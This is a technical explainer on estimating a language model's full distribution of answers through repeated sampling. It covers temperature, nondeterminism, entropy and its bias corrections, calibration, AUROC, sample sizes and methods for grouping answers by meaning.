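# Measuring a language model's whole distribution of answers instead of one output

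## What an answer distribution is and what one answer leaves out

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Software then draws a continuation at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same model the same question twice can produce two different answers. The *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers to one prompt, under fixed settings. A *sample* is one answer, from running the prompt once. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes a response as one realisation of a random variable.

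Most people who use or test a model look at one sample per prompt. That can be enough if the model gives the same answer 999 times in 1,000, because the first answer they see is almost certainly the typical one. But a single answer doesn't show whether it had a 99.9% or a 20% chance of appearing.

### From tokens to whole answers

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the model starts again from the longer text. The process stops when the draw lands on a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole string of tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

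p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. If "It's" has probability 0.3 as the first token, "Canberra" has 0.8 after "It's", and the end marker has 0.9 after that, then the string "It's Canberra" has probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216. Every other string gets a probability in the same way, including wrong and absurd ones. These probabilities make up the whole distribution, but there are too many to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different strings of ten tokens. Researchers instead estimate the distribution by drawing samples and counting how often each answer appears.

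The setting that most directly changes the draw is *temperature*, written T. Before the model's raw scores become probabilities, the software divides each score by T:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. The top token has probability 0.87 at T = 0.5, 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 2. Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across the tokens. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at T = 1 the software uses the distribution that training produced, unmodified. Temperature sampling is much older than language models, and *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites work on it from 1985.

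At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable next token, and the result is the *greedy answer*. This can differ from the model's most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "Canberra" with probability 0.4, and that "The" leads to two equally likely sentences while "Canberra" is always the whole answer. The greedy answer then starts with "The" and has probability 0.3, although the one-word answer "Canberra" has probability 0.4.

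A *base model* is trained only to predict text. A *post-trained model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions or earn rewards, and nearly every model the public uses is post-trained. Post-training can change the answer distribution a great deal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models collapse towards a single output where a spread of answers would be right, and a comparison with base models showed that post-training makes the collapse worse.

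The other fact is that many current models write out reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer a is then a sum over every reasoning text r that could come before it:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Suppose half the reasoning texts end in answer A and half in answer B, and each text makes its own answer nearly certain. In any single run, the token probabilities at the moment of answering would look like near-total confidence, even though the answer distribution is an even split. Detecting the split requires repeated runs, each with fresh reasoning.

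Outsiders can also measure the answer distributions of some leading commercial models only by running them repeatedly, so the methods that matter most for these models are those that need only the answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for an Anthropic model launched in September 2026, says the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. Reasoning is always on for that model too, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that a request to disable it returns an error.

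### From strings to meanings

A distribution over strings is rarely what anyone wants. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and a model that wavers between them is not unsure about the capital of France. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that say the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write the probability of a meaning c as

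p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every string s that has meaning c

In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The first two strings have the same meaning, so their probabilities are added, giving Paris 0.9 and London 0.1. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes the grouping step as a function that maps each output string to one of a finite set of classes. When samples are used instead of exact probabilities, a *grouping rule* assigns each sampled answer to a *meaning group*, and the share of samples in a group estimates that meaning's probability.

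Someone asks a model the same factual question ten times. The wordings vary, but seven answers mean A, two mean B and one means C. The estimated answer distribution is therefore 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The *top share*, the fraction of answers with the most common meaning, is 0.7.

### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

The top share ignores how the other three answers fall. *Shannon entropy* takes in the whole distribution:

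H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is the average surprise of a draw, measured in bits. A distribution with only one possible answer has an entropy of 0, and one with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The ten samples above have an entropy of 1.16 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, here about 2.2, which fits a distribution where one answer is much more common than the other two.

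In the Paris example, summing over meanings lowers the entropy from 1.36 bits to 0.47, so about two thirds of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. (Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they print 0.94 and 0.33.) Entropy over meaning groups is called *semantic entropy*.

Entropy often rises with temperature, as one would expect. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to name the best music album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. Only two albums ever came up. The favourite, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, had a share of 0.90 at temperature 0.8, 0.88 at 1.3 and 0.82 at 2.0, while entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.53 to 0.68 bits. The difference between 0.90 and 0.88 is one run out of 50, and even the very high temperature of 2.0 did little to weaken the model's preference.

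A higher temperature does not guarantee more varied answers, because temperature acts on each token separately. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy language model in which the entropy of the full text does not always increase with temperature. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the first token is "Maybe" with probability 0.9, followed by one of 1,024 equally likely endings, or "No" with probability 0.1, followed by nothing. At T = 1 the entropy is 9.5 bits. At T = 2 the choice of first token is more even, so the probability of "No" rises to 0.25. More of the answers stop there, and the entropy drops to 8.3 bits.

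Nothing described so far measures whether the answers are correct. A model can be right even when its samples vary, and it can also repeat the same mistake ten times. Two measures relate a model's confidence to its accuracy.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. A model is calibrated at 0.7 if its most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its top share is 0.7. If that answer is correct on only 50% of them, the model is overconfident at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of questions, so the top share of 0.7 on the single question with seven A's is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because A is either right or wrong.

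*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

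A confidence score can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

### What a single answer hides

In the running example, seven out of ten users would see answer A, three would see something else, and none could tell what the others got. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers about this problem. One complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find rarer behaviours. Even an extremely common pattern can be invisible in a single output. When Reif and colleagues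 repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, most of the figures were called Elara. A reader who saw only one of those biographies would have no reason to suspect that the name recurred.

A benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions, but it still depends partly on which answers were sampled. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. It varied even at temperature 0, perhaps partly because the timing and execution of tool calls can differ between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that one run per task is standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. A reported gain of two or three points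 may therefore be noise.

More questions would reduce that noise. They would do nothing about a deeper difficulty, which remains even when the average is exact. Consider two models that each score 50% with one answer per question. The *all-or-nothing model* is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The *coin-flip model* is right half the time on every question. Now draw ten answers per question:

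| | One answer | At least one of ten right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flip model | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If a model is right on question q with probability p_q, and its samples are independent, then at least one of k samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p_q)ᵏ, and all k are right with probability p_qᵏ. Averaging the first probability over the questions gives *coverage*, also written pass@k. For the coin-flip model with k = 10, these probabilities are 1 − 0.5¹⁰ and 0.5¹⁰.

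If answers can be checked, for example with software tests, the coin-flip model solves almost everything in ten attempts, while extra attempts don't help the all-or-nothing model. Resampling also exposes the coin-flip model's errors, because it gives both right and wrong answers to the same question, whereas the all-or-nothing model may give the same wrong answer every time. For someone who must rely on a single answer, the all-or-nothing model has the advantage of failing consistently on the same questions, so a user can learn which ones not to ask it.

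Real models fall between these extremes, and not all in the same place. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, ran eleven models eight times each on 45 auditing tasks. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Average of single runs | At least one of eight right | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 58% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 0% |
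| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average score, yet Gemini got eight tasks right every time and Kimi got none. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also match on coverage but still differ in the last column, so even two summary numbers can miss something. Kimi's chance of success varied by task. If it had been 29% on every task, Kimi would have succeeded at least once in eight attempts on about 94% of them. It did so on 58%, so some tasks were largely or wholly beyond it. Small gaps deserve caution because there are only 45 tasks, and the difference between 18% and 13% for the two OpenAI models is two tasks.

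Some developers and benchmark builders have started to report both how often at least one attempt at a task is right and how often all of them are. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), another benchmark with eight runs per task, treats the first rate as a ceiling on capability and the second as a floor on consistency. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends choosing between them by what the product needs, and describes the first as approaching 100% by ten attempts while the second falls to 0%. That is true of the coin-flip model, but for the all-or-nothing model both rates stay at 50% however many attempts it makes. The gap between the rates is therefore evidence of how the successes are spread over the tasks.

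Researchers use answer distributions to study a model's knowledge, uncertainty and dispositions. To study knowledge, they look for right answers that the model can produce but that a single sample often misses. To study uncertainty, they test whether disagreement among samples predicts that an answer is wrong. A *disposition* is a tendency to answer or act in a certain way that persists across samples, wordings and settings. To study dispositions, researchers separate these tendencies from accidents of a single run and estimate how often the model does something rare.

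## Drawing the answers: settings, wordings and sample size

An answer distribution holds only under fixed settings, so Garcia-Lorite and Merino first fix the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. They then start a new client for every run, with no earlier conversation in it. Otherwise the prompt for the second answer would include the first, which might make the model more likely to repeat that answer or to give a different one.

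Fixing the model means fixing its version, since a provider can put a newer model behind the same name. The system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's message, needs fixing too. Small additions to a prompt can greatly change the answers. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino added to their album question that the user was American, the share of *The Dark Side of the Moon* at temperature 0.8 fell from 0.90 to 0.36, and *Abbey Road* made up the other 0.64. Pooling the two sets of answers would give *The Dark Side of the Moon* a share of 0.63, which is wrong for both prompts.

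Changing the temperature also changes the distribution being measured. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier results unless the lower temperature is what one wants to study. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1 its average score is 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is right wherever that chance was above 1/2, and its score rises to 3/4. Each score is correct for its own temperature, but the second is not a steadier estimate of the first.

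Sometimes the temperature setting has no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A script that asks for temperature 0 will still run, so its author may record a setting that was never applied.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

A model's answers can still vary at temperature 0, even though sampling is no longer random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that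 difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* recounts a test in which Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Atil and colleagues ran six models five times on each of eight tasks at temperature 0. No model produced identical text on every task, but many of the differing answers meant the same thing.

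Hardware can also affect the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of GPUs can change greedy answers, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Anyone running their own model should therefore record the hardware along with the model version, full prompt, settings and date. They should also keep the full text of every answer so that they can regroup them later. This includes cut-off answers and refusals, which can also change with the random seed, because leaving them out would inflate the shares of the other answers.

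The formulas below assume that the samples are independent, meaning that one answer doesn't affect the next. Nobody outside the company can verify this for a closed model, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge. The provider could return a stored copy of an earlier answer or switch versions during the runs, and the text would look normal. Spreading the runs over several days and comparing early answers with late ones may reveal a change of model, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the samples are independent.

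### How precise a share is

If an answer has true probability p, its share in n independent samples has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.7, the standard error is 0.145 with 10 samples and 0.046 with 100, so ten times as many samples make the estimate only about three times as precise.

A common 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If seven of ten answers agree, it runs from 0.42 to 0.98. This method is unreliable for small samples. If all ten answers agree, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though ten runs can't rule out other answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the method for fewer than a few hundred data points and considers alternatives, including the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval runs from 0.40 to 0.89 for seven out of ten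 and from 0.72 to 1 for ten out of ten, so ten identical answers are compatible with a model that answers differently a quarter of the time.

Small samples also tend to overstate the top share, making a model look more decided than it is, because the largest group in a small sample is partly the largest by luck. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. The true top share is 0.5, but ten samples usually don't split evenly, so the average top share is 0.62.

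### Answers that have not appeared yet

An answer that never turns up in n samples may still be possible. If its probability is p, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 100 samples without a particular answer, its probability could still be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be about 0.3%.

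That bound applies to one answer named in advance, but all the unseen answers together can have a much larger probability. A model that picks evenly among 1,000 names will produce at most ten of them in ten samples, so the names it hasn't produced have a combined probability of at least 99%. Statisticians call this total the missing mass. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) describes it as the chance that the next sample will belong to a new group.

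The classic estimate of the missing mass, named after Good and Turing, is the number of groups seen exactly once divided by n. The reasoning is that if each sample is held back in turn, its group will be missing from the other samples only if that group was seen once. In the running example of seven A's, two B's and one C, only C appeared once, so an eleventh sample has roughly a 10% chance of giving a new answer. The estimate is crude at the extremes, since it is 0 if every group appeared at least twice and 1 if all the samples differ.

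Unseen answers also make entropy too low. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) notes that this bias has been known since 1955. When N is large enough, entropy computed from raw frequencies falls short by about

(K − 1) / (2N) nats

where K is the true number of groups and a nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits. For two equally likely answers and ten samples, the formula predicts an average estimate of 0.93 bits instead of 1. The exact average is 0.92.

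The bias is largest for the questions a model is least sure about, because their answers fall into the most groups. Ten samples can never give an entropy above 3.32 bits, the value when all ten answers differ, while the true entropy for a question with 50 equally likely answers is 5.64 bits.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall in practice in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They gave four sets of questions to five small open models and calculated entropy from ten samples, the usual number in this research. They compared this with a reference value based on 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. On average, the ten-sample figure was too low. Their correction reduced the mean squared error by 31% to 64% in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The reference value is also an estimate, so the true shortfall may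 be somewhat larger.

Their method builds on an older correction by Chao and Shen. The correction first shrinks every observed share to make room for the missing mass, so that 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then divides each group's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a group of that size would appear in the sample. C, at 0.09, had only a 61% chance of appearing in ten samples, so dividing by 0.61 increases its contribution to account for similar groups that did not appear.

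For the running example, the raw entropy is 1.16 bits. Adding (K − 1)/(2N), with K = 3 for the three observed groups, gives 1.30, and the Chao–Shen estimate is 1.45. These estimates differ widely for the same ten answers, and no formula can determine which is right. The only dependable remedy is to draw more samples. McCabe and Huang point out that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that the methods with the least bias tend to vary most from one sample to the next.

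### Asking again or asking differently

Running one prompt many times shows how a model responds to that exact text. But users phrase the same question in many ways, so researchers also need to run many wordings to see whether the answer depends on the phrasing.

Sampling noise and the effect of wording are easy to confuse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another. Its average is 50%, the same as for a model that is right half the time under both. With a single answer per wording, nobody could tell these models apart. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run per wording, so it treats its figure for the effect of wording as an upper bound that may include some run-to-run noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), one of several studies that test models' values with reworded questions, measures the two separately, using ten runs of one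 wording for sampling noise and 30 wordings at temperature 0 for the effect of phrasing.

Whether the prompt or resampling accounts for more of the variance depends on the measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to resampling. For fluency, which in creativity tests means the number of ideas, the prompt accounts for 4% and resampling for 34%.

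Two large studies of factual questions limited sampling noise and changed only the wording. In one, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models on every version, always taking the model's most probable option. Depending on the benchmark, an average of 15 to 30% of questions got more than one answer from the same model. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, possibly because they had been trained on the original wording, but their ranking hardly changed.

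Consistency rose with accuracy among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, but fell with it among smaller ones. Some of the smaller models that kept to one answer were usually wrong.

A paraphrase can accidentally change the question, so Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered their paraphrases more strictly. They discarded near-copies, then used one model to judge whether each paraphrase asked for the same information and another to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the result for 92 to 98% of the pairs they checked. Faghih and colleagues then used deterministic decoding to test 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions that required written answers.

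Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase sets had conflicting grades. An average can hide this because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across the paraphrases, yet it got mixed grades on 30% of the questions.

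These percentages do not measure how far the distributions moved. If rewording lowers an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer may flip even though the distribution has barely changed. If it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer stays the same and the study records no change. To measure the shift, researchers need to sample answers to each wording repeatedly, at the temperature people use in practice.

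### Error bars on a benchmark score

Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 100 questions ten times. Its answers to an easy question will mostly be right and its answers to a hard one mostly wrong, so the 1,000 answers provide less information than one answer to each of 1,000 different questions would. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error from those 100 averages.

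For N questions with k answers each, the variance of the overall score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / k) / N

The all-or-nothing model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Repeating a question therefore adds no information, so the model's score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points, which is far too small. For the coin-flip model, 1.6 points is correct, because its chance of success is the same on every question.

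*GYROval* (2026) cites a formula from survey statistics for the cases in between. Treating all the answers as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. For the all-or-nothing model ρ is 1, and for the coin-flip model it is 0. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, ρ is 1/3. With ten answers per question, the variance is then four times the naive figure and the standard error is twice as large.

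Repeats also have diminishing returns. In the same example, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths. Even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds, because the questions would still differ in difficulty.

All this assumes that the questions represent a larger population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on that population from accuracy on the fixed list of questions. If only the list matters, the variance between questions no longer adds to the uncertainty in the score, and one run would give the all-or-nothing model's exact score.

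Researchers disagree about whether it is worth asking a model the same question repeatedly. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that repeats were mostly a waste on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions and then on more wordings. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that averaging repeated answers can help a great deal.

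Messing was estimating a score, where most of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty, while Wang was comparing two models on the same questions, which cancels much of that variation and leaves mostly resampling noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models tested once each must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if their results aren't matched question by question. Matching the questions and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

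### How many samples to draw

The number of samples needed depends on the purpose. The figures below come from the formulas above, except the one for error detection, where ten is customary. They assume independent samples. Importance sampling can reduce the number needed for rare answers by drawing those answers more often and then correcting for the oversampling.

| Purpose | Samples | What that buys |
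|---|---|---|
| Flagging answers that may be wrong | About 10 per question | Shows strong disagreement, but gives only a rough entropy |
| Estimating a share near 0.7 | About 100 | A 95% margin of 0.09 either way |
| Estimating the same share closely | About 1,000 | A 95% margin of 0.03 either way |
| Telling a share of 0.7 from 0.6 under another prompt | About 350 per prompt | An 80% chance of detecting the difference |
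| Estimating entropy | At least 10 times the number of groups | A bias below about 0.05 nats |
| Measuring the effect of wording | At least 10 for each of 10 or more wordings | Separates phrasing from sampling noise |
| Scoring a model on a benchmark | 1 to 6 per question, on as many questions as possible | Most of the gain that repeats can give |
| Seeing a 1-in-1,000 answer at least once | About 3,000 | A 95% chance of success |
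| Measuring how often that answer occurs | About 100,000 | About 100 occurrences, for a standard error of 10% of the rate |

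## Grouping answers that mean the same

The top share and the entropy both depend on which answers count as the same. Suppose the question in the running example is about the capital of Australia, and the ten samples arrive in this order:

1. Canberra.
2. The capital of Australia is Canberra.
3. Sydney.
4. It's Canberra.
5. canberra
6. Australia's capital is Canberra.
7. The capital is Melbourne.
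8. Canberra is the capital.
9. It's Sydney.
10. Canberra

Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, so the top share is 0.7 and the entropy is 1.16 bits, as before. A program that compares exact strings would find ten different answers, because even "Canberra." and "Canberra" differ by a full stop. The top share would fall to 0.1 and the entropy would rise to 3.32 bits, so the model would seem to be guessing even though most of its answers agree.

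The simplest remedy is *normalised matching*, which ignores capitalisation, punctuation and extra spaces when comparing strings. It requires no model and very little computation. In the example it merges answers 1, 5 and 10, but still leaves eight groups and an entropy of 2.85 bits. It works best when answers have a fixed form, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Nakkiran and colleagues use only this method for mathematical questions once they have the final number or expression. Answers written as sentences need a rule that accounts for meaning.

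### Entailment in both directions

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as the same if each entails the other. To test this, they use a small language model trained to label an ordered pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put the question before each answer, because an answer like "Canberra" isn't true or false on its own.

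The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing group.
3. Run the classifier twice, once to test whether the group's member entails the new answer and once for the reverse.
4. If both results are "entailment", add the answer to that group and return to step 2 with the next answer.
5. Otherwise, try the next group. If no group matches, start a new one.

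With a perfect classifier, answer 1 starts the Canberra group and answer 2 joins it. Answer 3 doesn't match, so it starts the Sydney group. Answers 4, 5 and 6 join the Canberra group. Answer 7 matches neither group, so it starts a third, for Melbourne. Answer 8 joins the Canberra group. Answer 9 doesn't match the Canberra group but matches the Sydney group, so it joins that one. Answer 10 joins the Canberra group.

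That takes 11 comparisons, or 22 runs of the classifier. In the worst case, all ten answers have different meanings and the classifier has to compare all N(N − 1)/2 = 45 pairs. For 20 answers, the maximum is 190 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues considered this computation small because their classifier could compare a pair faster than the main model could generate one token.

Comparing each answer with only one member of a group is safe if sameness is transitive, so that whenever X means the same as Y and Y means the same as Z, X also means the same as Z. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes transitivity in its definition of semantic grouping. A real classifier sometimes accepts near matches, which can break transitivity and make the groups depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but noticed no problem when they inspected their results.

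They also checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two question sets. It was right 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. But if each of the 11 comparisons above had an independent 92.7% chance of being right, all 11 would be right only 43% of the time. Errors probably cluster on awkward questions, so the share of questions with no errors should be higher than 43%.

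A general language model can replace the classifier. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entailed the second. They chose GPT-3.5 for short answers partly because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

### Embeddings and canonical answers

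An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A model called an encoder produces one for each answer, and texts with similar content should get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, and it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Two answers go in the same group if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The encoder reads each answer once, so ten answers take ten passes, and comparing the embeddings takes very little compute.

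The threshold is hard to choose. McCabe and colleagues compared several rules with one person's grouping of 100 answers to each of 131 questions. They scored each rule by normalised mutual information, which runs from 0, when the two groupings are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. On questions with more than one group, an embedding rule scored 0.71 with a strict threshold and 0.27 with a loose one. Two-way entailment scored 0.72 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 0.64 with a small classifier. An embedding rule with a well-chosen threshold can therefore do about as well as entailment, but finding that threshold requires human labels, and creative answers may need a different one.

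A language model can also reduce each answer to a short *canonical* form. Nakkiran and colleagues prompt a model to keep only the core answer, expand abbreviations, write numbers as digits and put full dates in one format. They then normalise the resulting strings and have a model judge whether any that still differ, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", mean the same. In the running example, ten extractions would produce three distinct strings, and three comparisons would confirm that their meanings differ.

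The extraction instructions can also introduce errors. This prompt reduces a location to its most precise part, so "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". It would also reduce both "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" to "Portland", merging two different answers before any judge compared them.

A model can also group all the answers at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a model with the full list of answers and instructs it to give each one a group number, ignoring expressions of doubt, so "I guess Paris" goes in the same group as "Paris".

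| Rule | Model runs for N answers | Running example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised matching | None | 0 | Separates paraphrases |
| Two-way entailment | Up to N(N − 1), two per pair | 22 | Separates answers with different amounts of detail |
| Embedding similarity | N | 10 | Merges sentences that differ in one fact |
| Canonical answer | N, plus comparisons of the remaining strings | 13 | Depends on the extraction instructions |
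| Grouping in one call | 1 | 1 | All the answers must fit in one prompt |

### Training a comparison for the purpose

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the comparison of answers is the weak point of existing methods. They divide each method into two parts. A comparison s scores every pair of answers, which fills an N × N table S, and a summary F turns the table into one uncertainty score U:

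Sᵢⱼ = s(answer i, answer j | question)

U = F(S)

In the running example, S could have a 1 wherever two answers mean the same and a 0 elsewhere, and F could be the entropy of the resulting groups. Some other summaries use graded similarities without forming groups. Researchers have focused mostly on F and have usually borrowed s from models built for other tasks.

Hoche and colleagues tested the borrowed comparisons on pairs whose correct verdict they already knew. Each test used 1,000 pairs, except the second, for which they found 491. The last column gives the results for a comparison they trained themselves.

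| Pair of answers | Right verdict | Borrowed comparison | Trained comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence with the key fact changed | Different | 0.91 (general sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | Different | 0.87 (a language model's internal states) | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest right answers to a question | Same | 0.29 (entailment model) | 0.80 |
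| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Same | 0.27 (entailment model), 0.36 (general sentence encoder) | 0.57 |

In a typical pair from the first test, one sentence named Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and the other named Alfred Wallace. The general encoder gave these contradictory pairs an average score of 0.91, but gave the matching pairs in the last test an average of 0.36. No threshold could sort typical pairs of both kinds correctly, because the contradictory ones scored higher.

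The entailment model failed for a different reason. It may have judged entailment correctly, but entailment in both directions is a stricter requirement than giving the same answer to the question. "Charles Darwin" doesn't imply that the book came out in 1859, so a longer answer that adds the date fails the test in one direction.

To train a better comparison, Hoche and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and another model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each they took a right answer a, a second right answer r and a wrong answer w, and trained an encoder to minimise

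max(0, s(a, w) − s(a, r) + 0.2)

If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.8, and a right answer and the wrong one have a similarity of 0.7, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the first similarity is at least 0.2 higher than the second. The encoder takes the question as input along with each answer. Because all three answers respond to the same question, the encoder can't separate them by topic and has to use the fact on which they differ.

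They then put the trained encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores and tested these on six other models and six question sets, three of which used images. Each model answered three of the sets, which gave 18 combinations and 126 comparisons. The new encoder improved results in 120 of them. The best score with the new encoder had a mean AUROC of 0.76 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.68 for the strongest existing score, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. Comparing 20 answers took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with the entailment model.

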